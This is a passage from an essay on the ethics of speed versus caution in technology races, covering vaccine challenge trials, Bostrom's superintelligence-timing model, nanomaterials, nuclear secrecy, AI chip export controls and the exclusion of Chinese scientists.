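| Situation | Lives lost through the longer test, if the country's vaccine is sound |
|---|---|
| No rival | 12,000 |
| The rival supplies everyone | 6,000 |
| The rival supplies half the people who need it | 9,000 |

The delay from the longer test causes fewer deaths because the rival's vaccine is already saving people by the tenth month. The rival's victory is a further reason to hurry only if the rival would use it to do harm, for example by demanding territory from other countries in exchange for doses. Losing sales or prestige hurts the country, but the rival gains about as much, so avoiding that loss is a poor reason to put anyone else at risk. In Gan's model, though, this kind of loss accounts for most of a racing AI company's reluctance to wait.

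### Infecting volunteers to save time

The Covid-19 pandemic produced a strong case for speed. *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith, 2020) proposed replacing the usual large trial with a human challenge trial, in which researchers give volunteers a vaccine or a placebo and then deliberately expose them to the virus. A challenge trial might need about 100 people, while an ordinary trial needs thousands because most participants never encounter the virus.

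Researchers would first infect a few unvaccinated volunteers to find a dose that reliably caused infection without making them sicker than usual. In the main trial, they would infect one small group at a time so they could stop early if the vaccine made the disease worse. Everyone would stay in isolation until they were no longer infectious. If the vaccine worked, at least 3,000 more people, including the elderly, would receive it in an ordinary safety study lasting several months.

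Eyal and colleagues argued that adults may accept danger to benefit others, as volunteer firefighters and living organ donors do. They proposed recruiting only healthy people aged 20 to 45 from places where the virus was spreading fast. Many volunteers would have caught it anyway, and in the trial they would get the best available care. The added risk might be small or even negative, while a vaccine that arrived a few months sooner could save many thousands of lives.

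The plan does give up some safety information. A study with 3,000 vaccinated people would probably miss a harm that affects 1 in 10,000, whereas Pfizer's trial, which vaccinated about 21,500, had only about a 12 percent chance of missing it.

Solbakk, Bentzen and colleagues (2020), in *Back to WHAT?*, opposed challenge trials for Covid-19. They distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from ignorance, where people do not know all the possible outcomes. Nobody then knew the long-term effects of the virus, and no treatment reliably cured it, so they doubted that anyone could give informed consent to being infected. They also worried that payment would attract people who had lost their jobs, and that trials on healthy young volunteers might reveal little about how well a vaccine would protect older people.

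The best reply is that people can consent to unknown risks if researchers admit that the risks are unknown. Early heart-transplant patients did not know the odds either. The objection about payment is harder to answer. However, more than 30,000 people had offered to take part by late 2020, which suggests that researchers could have been selective.

Challenge trials did not speed up the first vaccines. Ordinary trials finished first because the virus was spreading so fast. Solbakk and colleagues cited an estimate that it might take one to two years to develop a reliable way of infecting volunteers. A British study infected its first volunteers in March 2021, three months after Britain began vaccinating. *Leishmaniac Quest for Developing a Novel Vaccine Platform* reports that the study had over $45 million in government funding. None of the first 36 volunteers became seriously ill.

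Nobody knew in March 2020 how fast the ordinary trials would go, so this does not refute the argument for challenge trials. But it shows that a shorter test saves lives only if testing is what delays a vaccine. Evans (2020) made a similar point about distribution in *Human Infection Challenge Studies*, arguing that challenge trials are valuable only if people can expect the vaccine to reach those who need it.

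### Bostrom's case for superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his warnings about human extinction, extends the argument about delay to everyone alive. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

He supposes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence could cure aging, so that everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, the average remaining life would rise to about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone as soon as someone launches it. For people who only want to live as long as possible, launching now is better than never launching if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or x is below about 97 percent.

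Developers could also wait while safety research lowers the risk. In Bostrom's simplest model, the starting risk is p and falls at a rate r. The yearly death rate is m₀ before a successful launch (1/40) and m₁ after it (1/1,400). The wait that gives people the longest lives on average is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the formula gives less than zero, it is best to launch at once. For some possible rates of progress, it gives these results:

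| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

In the second row, waiting a year lowers a 19 percent risk of dying in the launch by about 2 percentage points. Over the same year, 2.5 percent of people die of ordinary causes. About a fifth of them would have died in the launch anyway, so the additional deaths from waiting also come to about 2 percent of people. When safety research is very slow, waiting reduces the risk so little that people should accept even a 50 percent risk immediately.

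These results are very sensitive to the death rate. An annual death rate of 2.5 percent would mean about 200 million deaths a year worldwide, but the actual number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. The model spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now. With a realistic death rate, the 8-month wait in the table becomes roughly ten years, even after accounting for people aging while they wait.

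In Bostrom's more complicated versions of the argument, people wait longer if they care less about the distant future, or if they would refuse to bet the life they have on a much longer one. Giving priority to the old and the sick shortens the wait, since they have the least time left. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system, so he favors reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before release. During the pause, developers would keep testing, launch soon if the system passed, and wait if it failed. His argument therefore supports hurrying the development but not the final tests, whichever country gets there first.

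In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that this leaves out future generations and consent. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent chance of extinction in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom once estimated that at least 10 million billion people could live on Earth in the future. If their lives count as much as ours, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is as bad as losing 10 billion lives, more than the number of people alive today.

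Someone dying of cancer could answer that she is being asked to give up her life for people who do not exist and who will miss nothing if they never do. This is a strong answer, though philosophers have long disagreed about it. Bostrom does not rely on it. He leaves the question of future generations to later work and writes that his calculations alone do not support any particular policy.

### Quick tests and bad tests

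In April 2020, the ethicists Alex John London and Jonathan Kimmelman published "Against Pandemic Research Exceptionalism" in the journal *Science*. They argued that an emergency does not excuse weaker research, because research is meant to tell doctors what works, and doctors need to know that more than ever in a pandemic. According to Simmons (2020), in *COVID-19 Treatments*, they found many of the first Covid-19 studies badly designed or misleadingly reported, and feared that hundreds more would repeat each other's work and, by chance, make ineffective treatments appear to work.

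They wanted doctors to join large trials that compare several treatments at once. RECOVERY, a British trial of this kind, began in March 2020. Within about three months, it had shown that the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine did not help hospital patients and that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. American regulators had authorized hydroxychloroquine on weak evidence, and they withdrew the authorization that June.

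A supporter of speed can accept all of this, because London and Kimmelman object to bad tests, and some quick tests are good. A challenge trial, for example, has a placebo group like any other trial. Researchers can also save time on procedure. *Adapting research ethics for global health crises* found that pandemic guidelines were meant to keep the usual ethical standards but apply them more flexibly, for instance by letting ethics committees meet online.

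The question is hardest when patients are dying now and good evidence would take years to collect. A weaker test may then be the best choice because of what those patients could gain, as it can be for some cancer drugs. A foreign company's progress on the same drug does not add to that justification, because it does not make weak evidence any stronger.

### People who did not agree to the risk

Most people whom a technology endangers did not volunteer for the risk, and the number of expected deaths captures only part of what is wrong with imposing it on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk compares giving one person a 90 percent chance of being killed with giving each of 100 people a 1 percent chance. The first choice causes slightly fewer deaths on average, but it seems terribly unfair to that one person.

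A strict right not to be put at risk would not work, because it would let anyone forbid their neighbors to drive. The entry suggests a weaker right, which others may override when the risk is part of a fair exchange. For example, a driver endangers the people on her street, but they are also allowed to drive, and they all benefit from having roads.

Two racing countries could perhaps claim to be exchanging risks, since each endangers the other and each has a chance at the prize. They can't claim this with countries that are not racing. When the United States tested nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, for example, it exposed the islanders to a danger they did not impose on Americans in return.

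A defender of racing can reply that outsiders often benefit. People in countries with no drug industry received Covid-19 vaccines, though late, and a cure for aging would be worth a great deal to them. Nobody asked everyone's permission before introducing electricity, and requiring such permission would have stopped most of the progress that made people richer and healthier.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) accepts that giving every person a veto would amount to a ban, and argues that AI companies instead need collective consent from an informed public, which is a matter for politics. He also shows how a risk limit that sounds reasonable can fail in a race. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2 percent chance of extinction in return for the benefits of AI. If each new model carried that risk separately, extinction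 would be more likely than not after 35 releases, and several competing companies could release that many in a few years.

The risks of similar models are probably correlated, since one model behaving well is some evidence that the next will too. Even so, a limit on risk should cover all competitors together. Otherwise each can stay within its own limit while the total risk keeps rising.

### Harm that nobody can undo

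Under the precautionary principle in treaties and European law, governments may, and often should, take measures against a danger that scientists have good reason to suspect but can't yet prove, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This is narrower than the common interpretation that nobody should do anything that might be dangerous. Under the legal principle, a company can't defend an untested product by pointing out that nobody has shown it to be harmful, but the principle does not settle how long a test should last.

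Delay can also be dangerous, as opponents of further testing usually point out. People may die waiting for a vaccine, so irreversible harm to individuals can be a reason for speed as well as for caution. But a government that has waited too long can still release the vaccine, whereas it can't take back a virus that spreads by itself. Irreversibility favors waiting most strongly when a mistake could leave nobody able to correct it. Bostrom warns that a pause might also become permanent, but later generations could at least decide to end it.

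*Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes a firmer rule, under which it is wrong to risk more harm than anyone could realistically repair. It is hard to know how far to take this rule, since driving also risks deaths, which nobody can repair. The rule is most convincing for disasters large enough to destroy the hospitals and governments needed to repair the harm.

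A close rival can make it impossible to test for long enough and still finish first. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines when a developer can pause AI development to keep the danger below a fixed ceiling without losing its lead. In one scenario, the developer is 12 months ahead but would need 35.5 months of safety research to stay below the ceiling, even if it paused immediately. It would have to either exceed the ceiling or lose its lead. If the rival's system would be equally dangerous and the rival's victory would be no worse than the developer's, the developer has no good reason to exceed the ceiling.

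### Trust after a failure

In April 2016, the Philippines began giving schoolchildren Dengvaxia, a new dengue vaccine, less than four months after approving it. More than 800,000 children received it. In November 2017, its maker, Sanofi, announced that the vaccine could make dengue worse in children who had never had the disease. The share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines were important fell from 93 percent in 2015 to 32 percent in 2018. In 2019, a measles outbreak killed more than 500 people, most of them young children, though measles vaccination had been falling before Sanofi's announcement.

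One company's failure can make parents distrust vaccines that other companies made and tested properly. A developer that considers only its own sales will give too little weight to this shared risk.

But regulators can also lose trust by being cautious. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters because they thought it was letting patients die while it waited for evidence. Regulators may do best to say openly what they have not yet tested. Most Filipino parents probably assumed that the testing had been done, whereas AIDS patients who took experimental drugs knew they were taking a risk.

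### The nanomaterials moratorium

Nanomaterials are a good test of these arguments because companies were selling them before anyone knew much about their dangers. In *No Small Matter!* (2002), the ETC Group, a small campaigning organization based in Canada, called on leaders at that year's United Nations summit in Johannesburg to declare an immediate moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials.

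Its evidence came mostly from scientists who supported nanotechnology. At an Environmental Protection Agency meeting in March 2002, researchers from Rice University reported that nanoparticles built up in the livers of laboratory animals and could enter living cells. One of them, Mark Wiesner, asked whether carbon nanotubes, which are long and thin like asbestos fibers, would be a great advance or "the next asbestos." Wiesner thought they were not much of a threat yet because they clumped together, but other researchers were looking for ways to separate them.

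The ETC Group also complained that regulators treated tiny particles like the familiar material. The FDA had decided that nanoscale titanium dioxide in sunscreen was just a grade of an ingredient it had already approved, although the new particles were transparent and the old ones were white. Meanwhile, companies were telling patent offices that their nanomaterials were new.

ETC Group's *Size Matters!* (2003) repeated the call for a moratorium. Another ETC Group report also proposed ending all research on molecular manufacturing. Nanotechnology officials and observers told Semiconductor Digest that this report raised important questions but made misguided recommendations.

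In July 2004, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering published a report at the British government's request. They rejected a general ban, but wanted regulators to treat a chemical in nanoparticle form as a new substance, independent scientists to check nanoparticles before companies put them in consumer products, and factories to handle them as hazardous until tests showed otherwise. The ETC Group took some comfort from this, but said the report had also found significant gaps in regulation, in a comment carried by the campaign site GMWatch (2004).

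Later research has partly confirmed Wiesner's fear. In 2008, scientists in Edinburgh injected nanotubes into the abdomens of mice. Within a week, long, straight nanotubes caused the same kind of inflammation and scarring as asbestos, while short or tangled ones did not. In 2014, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of nanotube as possibly causing cancer in humans and said there was too little evidence to classify the others. Titanium dioxide seems safe in sunscreen, because hardly any gets through healthy skin, but inhaling it as a spray is riskier. The European Union banned it as a food coloring in 2022 because its experts could no longer rule out damage to DNA.

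Nobody has found an epidemic of disease caused by nanomaterials. But asbestos can take 40 years to cause cancer, so workers who breathed in nanotubes in 2005 might still fall ill.

On this evidence the Royal Society had the better policy. A general moratorium would have stopped many harmless products along with a few dangerous ones, since the danger depends on a particle's shape and on whether anyone breathes it in. But the ETC Group was right that companies should not have sold materials that nobody had tested. The Royal Society's recommendations were also slow to become law. The European Union's main chemicals law set no specific testing requirements for nanomaterials until 2020. A moratorium would at least have given manufacturers a reason to pay for the tests sooner.

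There was little reason to rush nanotubes to market. No lives depended on stronger tennis rackets, and it would not have mattered much if Japan had sold them first. The experiment with mice took a week, so testing nanotubes for the most obvious danger would hardly have delayed their sale.

### When both sides could accept a shorter test

Defenders of speed and defenders of caution could agree on a shorter test if the people at risk were volunteers, someone could reverse a mistake, the injured would receive compensation, and the developers had a rule for stopping. Real cases meet these conditions to very different degrees:

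| | Covid-19 challenge trial | Nanotubes in 2002 | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | Yes | No, and few workers or customers knew of the danger | Only a few of those at risk |
| Reversibility | Researchers can stop the trial, but a volunteer could die | Companies can stop selling them, but nobody can easily remove fibers from lungs | Perhaps none |
| Compensation | Possible, if someone arranges it in advance | Possible, but perhaps decades later | None after extinction |
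| Stopping rule | Small groups in turn, with a halt if the vaccine makes the disease worse | None | Repeated tests before launch, if the developer obeys them |

Consent means little if volunteers need the money too badly to refuse, so researchers should check why people are volunteering as well as whether they understand the danger.

The philosopher Endörfer sees compensation as a likely compromise for activities that are very useful but sometimes hurt people, since a ban would sacrifice too much. Compensation also gives developers a reason to be careful, but it works only if the developer can pay and someone can show what caused the injury. According to Solbakk and colleagues, American research sponsors in 2020 had no legal duty to pay for the care of volunteers they injured, and the national compensation program for vaccines did not cover experimental ones. A government that wants a faster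 trial could begin by requiring sponsors to pay for that care and extending the program to experimental vaccines.

Competition puts the most pressure on the stopping rule, which sets the test results that would halt a project. Developers should write it before the test begins, when they do not yet know which result would suit them, and give someone outside the project the power to enforce it. Bostrom notes that tests are useful only if the people in charge let the results change their decision. OpenAI's 2025 safety rules allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a model with weaker ones. Relaxing them does little harm if the competitor's model has already made them pointless, but otherwise the exception weakens the rule when the company is most tempted to break it.

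## Who may take part

An outsider can enforce a project's stopping rule only if the people running the project let outsiders in, and people in a race have reasons to keep them out. Governments deny other countries access to a technology to protect a lead, exclude scientists who might help a rival, and seldom ask the public whether to race at all. Some exclusion is plainly justified, such as keeping bomb designs from a hostile dictator. But it often harms people who were no threat, and an excluded country may build the technology by itself.

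### Britain after 1946

Britain began the first research project to design an atomic bomb, and its findings helped persuade the United States to start the Manhattan Project. British scientists then worked at Los Alamos. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed that their countries would keep collaborating after the war.

The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on August 1, 1946, ended the collaboration. It put atomic energy under a civilian commission and made it a serious crime to pass on secret data about nuclear weapons, with no exception for allies. Congress was worried about spies. Earlier that year the public had learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that included a British physicist, Alan Nunn May. Congress also did not know about the 1944 agreement. The act's sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, reportedly told Churchill years later that there would have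 been no act if he had seen the agreement.

In January 1947, British ministers secretly decided to build their own bomb. Britain tested one in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in November 1957, and in July 1958 the United States agreed to share weapons information with it again. The 1946 US law that had cut off this sharing probably delayed Britain by several years, but it also strengthened the case for an independent British weapons industry.

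The delay to Britain's bomb does not seem to have protected anyone. Britain was not going to attack the United States, and the Soviet Union already had the American design, partly from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British mission. His case was a good reason to distrust British security checks, but he had given away the design before Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

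Working alone also made the British program more dangerous. Britain built two reactors at Windscale, in the north of England, to make plutonium, and its engineers had limited access to what the Americans had learned about similar reactors. In October 1957 one of the reactors caught fire and spread radioactive iodine over the surrounding farms. The government had farmers across about 200 square miles pour away their milk. Managers had been pushing the reactor hard to supply the hydrogen bomb program, so American advice might not have prevented the fire. But Prime Minister Harold Macmillan held back the official report, partly because he feared that publishing it would spoil his chance of restoring cooperation with the United States.

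### NASA and China

Since 2011, Congress has forbidden NASA to spend money on direct cooperation with the Chinese government or Chinese companies unless Congress and the FBI approve. The rule is called the Wolf Amendment, after Frank Wolf, the Republican congressman who wrote it. Wolf worried about spying, since a rocket that launches satellites is much like one that carries warheads, and he also objected to China's treatment of its people.

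China has done well in space without NASA. It landed a probe on the far side of the Moon in 2019, finished a space station in 2022 and brought back rocks from the far side in 2024. China had approved its plan for a space station in 1992, before the amendment, so people who sometimes credit the amendment with provoking all this overstate its effect. At most, it helped to rule out the alternative, which was Chinese participation in the International Space Station. There is also no clear sign that the amendment slowed China down.

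The law also hampered American scientists. China brought back Moon rocks in 2020, but researchers with NASA grants could not ask to study them until NASA obtained permission about three years later. In 2013, NASA staff turned Chinese astronomers away from a conference on distant planets, and several American astronomers said they would boycott it. Wolf protested that his law did not cover such meetings, and NASA reversed the decision. Officials who fear breaking a rule may apply it more widely than its author intended.

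The amendment is hardest to defend where it discourages talk about safety. In 2025 a NASA official said that China's space agency had, for the first time, contacted NASA about a possible collision between two satellites and offered to move its own. Debris from a collision in orbit endangers every country's satellites, so the two agencies should be able to contact each other about such risks routinely, however little they trust each other.

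### AI chips

The United States tightened its October 2022 limits on selling AI chips to China in 2023 and 2024. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced caps on chip imports for a large middle group of countries, which Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) describes as running "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia." Two days before the rule was to take effect, the Trump administration said it would withdraw it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

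The United States then loosened its limits on China as well. Officials had reviewed applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip there with a presumption of denial. In January 2026 they began reviewing them case by case under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The United States approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

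By then the Chinese government was the one delaying the chips, because it wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. In November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without Chinese approval. On November 17, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping them and gave no reason.

The day before, the United States had tightened its own rules again. Chinese companies could not freely buy the best chips, but they could rent time on them in data centers abroad. The new rule prevents most of these rentals. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that it also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the commerce secretary saw a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers would pass them on.

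The reasons for excluding China are serious. Advanced AI could help an army plan attacks and help criminals with hacking or biological weapons. But AI chips also run medical software and translation services, so the controls deny ordinary Chinese people much more than the 1946 act denied the British. The five other countries have a further complaint. A university in Brazil may need a license from Washington because of what a smuggler might do, although nobody has accused Brazil of planning to misuse AI.

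### Did the chip controls slow China or spur it?

The controls seem to have slowed China so far. Chinese-made AI chips are weaker than American ones, and Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, cannot get enough of the fast memory these chips need. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from a research group that tracks computing power, suggests that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that figure could be about 1 percent in 2028.

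Smugglers have weakened the export controls on AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 they had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's earlier H100 chips, though the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 660,000 figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

There is also good evidence that the controls led Chinese companies to buy more from domestic suppliers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) that the company had about 95 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips before the controls. According to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, analysts expected Chinese makers to have half of that market in 2026. The Chinese share of the market for chipmaking machines rose from between 10 and 15 percent before the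 controls to 35 percent in 2025.

However, a rising market share for Chinese chips can mislead, because China can become more independent while falling further behind. Suppose Chinese companies used to buy 100 chips a year, 5 of them Chinese, and now buy 50, of which 25 are Chinese. The domestic share has risen from 5 percent to 50 percent and domestic production has grown fivefold, but the country gets half as many new chips each year.

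It is also hard to know what China would have done without the controls. The government had been trying to build up its chip industry since 2014, at an estimated cost of $150 billion. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* argues that the government has always wanted both American chips and independence from them, so selling it more chips would not make it give up on independence. An essay in American Affairs replies that the government's wishes were not enough, because Chinese chipmakers had to compete with the best in the world and, without the controls, would have stayed reluctant to use inferior Chinese machines. CSIS gives this view some support, reporting that decades of official pressure on Chinese companies to buy local chips had produced disappointing results.

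Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how many times as much AI computing power the United States would have as China under different policies:

| | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict controls, well enforced | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict controls give the United States a larger lead in every column. But if strict controls cause Chinese production to grow fast rather than slowly, the fair comparison for 2030 is between strict controls with fast growth and looser controls with slow growth. The lead is fivefold in both cases, so strict controls would have enlarged it for only a few years.

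The controls may also have changed the kind of AI that China builds. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted how often programmers copied open language-model projects to modify them. Around the time of major American policy changes, copying rose by 0.143 copies per project per week for projects associated with China, compared with 0.012 for American ones. The Chinese increase is only about one extra copy per project every seven weeks, and new Chinese models were attracting attention anyway. But it makes sense that people who might lose access to foreign systems would prefer software they can run and alter themselves.

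A few years' delay can be valuable if someone uses the time to make AI safer. Anthropic and others who favor strict controls argue that the United States can safely slow down only if China is slowed too. If American companies keep racing, the delay protects their lead without giving safety researchers any more time.

### Scientists under suspicion

A government can also exclude individual scientists by refusing them visas, denying them access to secret work or prosecuting them. In May 2020, President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that he said helped the Chinese military. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University estimated that the order could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 graduate students a year. Many of them would have had no tie to the military except the university they had attended.

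The Justice Department began the China Initiative in November 2018 to catch people who stole American technology for China. Some of its cases were serious. For example, a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal the design of a jet engine's fan blades. But prosecutors also charged professors who had stolen nothing, accusing them of hiding Chinese jobs or grants when they applied for American funding. In December 2021, *MIT Technology Review* found that nearly 90 percent of the people charged were of Chinese heritage, and that courts had convicted only about a quarter of those charged. Some of those not convicted were abroad, where American police could not arrest them.

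Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was the first professor to go on trial. Prosecutors said that he had concealed a post at a Beijing university to get NASA money that the Wolf Amendment would have barred him from receiving. FBI agents had watched him for 21 months. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and a judge acquitted him in September 2021. He returned to his laboratory the following February, two years after his arrest.

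The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the department's head of national security, said he had found no evidence that prosecutors were biased, but that the initiative had created a harmful impression that they treated people of Chinese descent differently. The department continued to prosecute theft. In 2024 it charged Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, with stealing secrets about the company's AI computers.

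### What suspicion costs

In 2023, Yu Xie and colleagues published a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities. It found that 72 percent did not feel safe as researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had won federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying again. Worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, and many who had thought about leaving may stay. But the group also tracked scientists' moves through the addresses on their papers, and found that the number moving from the United States to China had been rising and rose faster after 2018.

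Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues found that, as relations between the United States and China worsened, Chinese students became about 15 percent less likely to choose an American doctoral program. Those who did come became 4 percent less likely to stay afterwards. Many went to other English-speaking countries, so the United States lost their work but did not keep them out of science. Ethnically Chinese scientists already in the United States became 2 to 6 percent less productive.

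The initiative's effect is difficult to separate from that of other changes in these years. Chinese universities were offering better salaries, the pandemic closed borders, and Asian Americans faced more hostility in general. The initiative cannot have caused all of the departures, but the survey suggests that it caused some.

Losing a scientist can matter a great deal. Qian Xuesen helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and advised the military on rockets during the Second World War. In 1950 the American government took away his security clearance because it suspected him of being a Communist. It kept him in the country for five years and let him go to China in 1955, where he led the program that built China's first ballistic missiles. Dan Kimball, a former secretary of the Navy, called the treatment of Qian the stupidest thing the United States ever did. China had Soviet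 help too, and might have built missiles without Qian, but probably not as soon.

The United States has more to lose now. MacroPolo, a research group, found in 2022 that 38 percent of the leading AI researchers working at American institutions had gone to college in China, slightly more than had gone to college in the United States.

### Fairness and security

Suppose 50,000 researchers have ties to China and 50 of them are spies. Suppose also that a security check catches 90 percent of the spies and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else. It would flag 45 spies and about 1,000 innocent people. The numbers are invented, but whenever spies are rare, even a good check will mostly flag people who have done nothing wrong.

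The check still has some use, because 45 spies could do enormous harm. Its fairness depends largely on what happens to the people it flags. An innocent scientist can reasonably be expected to accept an interview or a delay before starting secret work, but not an arrest and two years away from her laboratory to make other people a little safer.

Nationality is also a poor guide to loyalty. Fuchs had become a British citizen, and Theodore Hall, who gave the Soviet Union details of the same bomb, was born in New York. The British made the mistake of judging loyalty by nationality when they kept Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees from the Nazis, out of secret work on radar. The two men turned to uranium instead, and in March 1940 they calculated that a bomb might need only a few kilograms of it, a result that contributed to Britain's own atomic research.

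Protecting secrets is usually better than excluding a whole group of people. A company can limit who has access to an AI model's weights, record who copies them and apply the same rules to everybody. This would stop some American-born spies as well as Chinese ones, and most researchers would have no need to leave. But such rules don't help much when the Chinese government is threatening a scientist's family in China. A laboratory may have to ask about such threats, though it should ask about any country that makes them.

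### The nano-divide

Poorer countries may be left out of a race because they can't afford to take part, even if no rule excludes them. In the early 2000s, people began to worry about a "nano-divide" between countries that could develop nanotechnology and those that could not.

In *Nanotechnology and the Developing World* (2005), Fabio Salamanca-Buentello and colleagues at the University of Toronto asked 63 experts, 38 of them from developing countries, which uses of nanotechnology would help poor people most within ten years. After several rounds of discussion and ranking, the experts put energy first, including cheaper solar cells, followed by farming and clean water. The researchers proposed that rich countries and foundations pay for research on these problems, and noted that China, India, Brazil and others already had their own nanotechnology programs.

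Noela Invernizzi and Guillermo Foladori, who studied technology and development in Latin America, thought this was too optimistic. Poor people often lack clean water because nobody has built the pipes or because they can't pay, and a better filter would solve neither problem. The companies that held the patents would also decide what to make and how much to charge. The ETC Group added that new materials could replace rubber, copper and platinum, which some poor countries depend on selling.

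Both sides were partly right. Indian scientists developed a cheap filter that uses tiny particles of iron compounds to remove arsenic from drinking water, and it now serves roughly a million people. China went on to publish more research on nanotechnology than any other country. But both countries had large universities and governments willing to pay. The poorest countries still do very little of this research, and most of the research money in rich countries went to problems that mattered to rich customers.

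### Who owns the computing power

The divide in AI is easier to measure because AI depends so heavily on chips. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The remaining 18 percent is spread across all other countries, which have nearly four-fifths of the world's people. Per person, the United States has roughly 75 times as much computing power as these other countries.

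Five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 percent of all AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Even rich allies of the United States are far behind it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Europe's major known AI data centers together seem to have less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic.

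*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) divided the world into countries whose public data centers can train AI models, countries whose data centers are better suited to running existing models, and a "Compute Desert" with neither. A later count in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* found 24 countries in the first group and 9 in the second, which leaves most countries in the desert. Brazil was the only South American country with either kind of data center, and South Africa the only African one.

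People in countries without data centers can still use AI. A teacher in Kenya can use an American model over the internet, or download a small Chinese one for free and run it on her own computer. If American controls did encourage China to release open models, they may have given people in poor countries more choice. AI prices have also fallen very fast.

A country that only uses AI has little influence over how others build it. It cannot inspect a model's training or order a company to stop it. Building a data center may not help as much as a government hopes, because the company that runs it may be subject to another country's laws. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* examined 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 48 percent of them, measured by investment.

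### Should everyone affected have a say?

Many political philosophers think that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, a view they call the all-affected principle. It explains why it seems wrong for a factory owner to decide alone how much poison to put in a town's river. Every person on Earth would seem to be owed a say in a race to build superintelligence under this principle.

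Taken literally, the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it goes too far. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a woman with four suitors. Her choice of husband deeply affects all four, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it. Robert Goodin raised a different problem in 2007. Nobody knows whom a decision will affect until someone has chosen the options, and that choice also affects people. He concluded that, strictly speaking, almost everyone in the world should have a vote on almost everything.

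A narrower principle avoids most of these problems. The suitors have no right to marry the woman, so she does not wrong them by refusing. But people do have a right not to be exposed to serious danger without good reason. It therefore makes sense to give a say to people whom a project could kill or ruin, and not to everyone whose life it might change. Under this principle, the Marshall Islanders would have had a very strong claim to a say, while a Japanese tire maker who loses sales to a better American tire would have none.

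Worldwide participation also faces practical objections. Eight billion people cannot discuss the design of an AI model, and many live under governments that would answer for them without asking. A race may also be over before any worldwide discussion finishes. These are good reasons not to wait for a world vote, but they don't justify consulting nobody. Governments already consult people about much smaller dangers, such as those from a new airport, and people can have a say through a hearing or a right to compensation as well as a vote.

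The objection about expertise is right that most people know too little to judge technical questions, such as how likely a nanotube is to cause cancer. But experts have no special knowledge of how much danger is worth accepting for a cure for aging, or whether losing a race to China would be worse than a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Similarly, a surgeon tells patients the odds of an operation, but her training does not give her the right to decide for them whether to have it.

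### Citizens' panels

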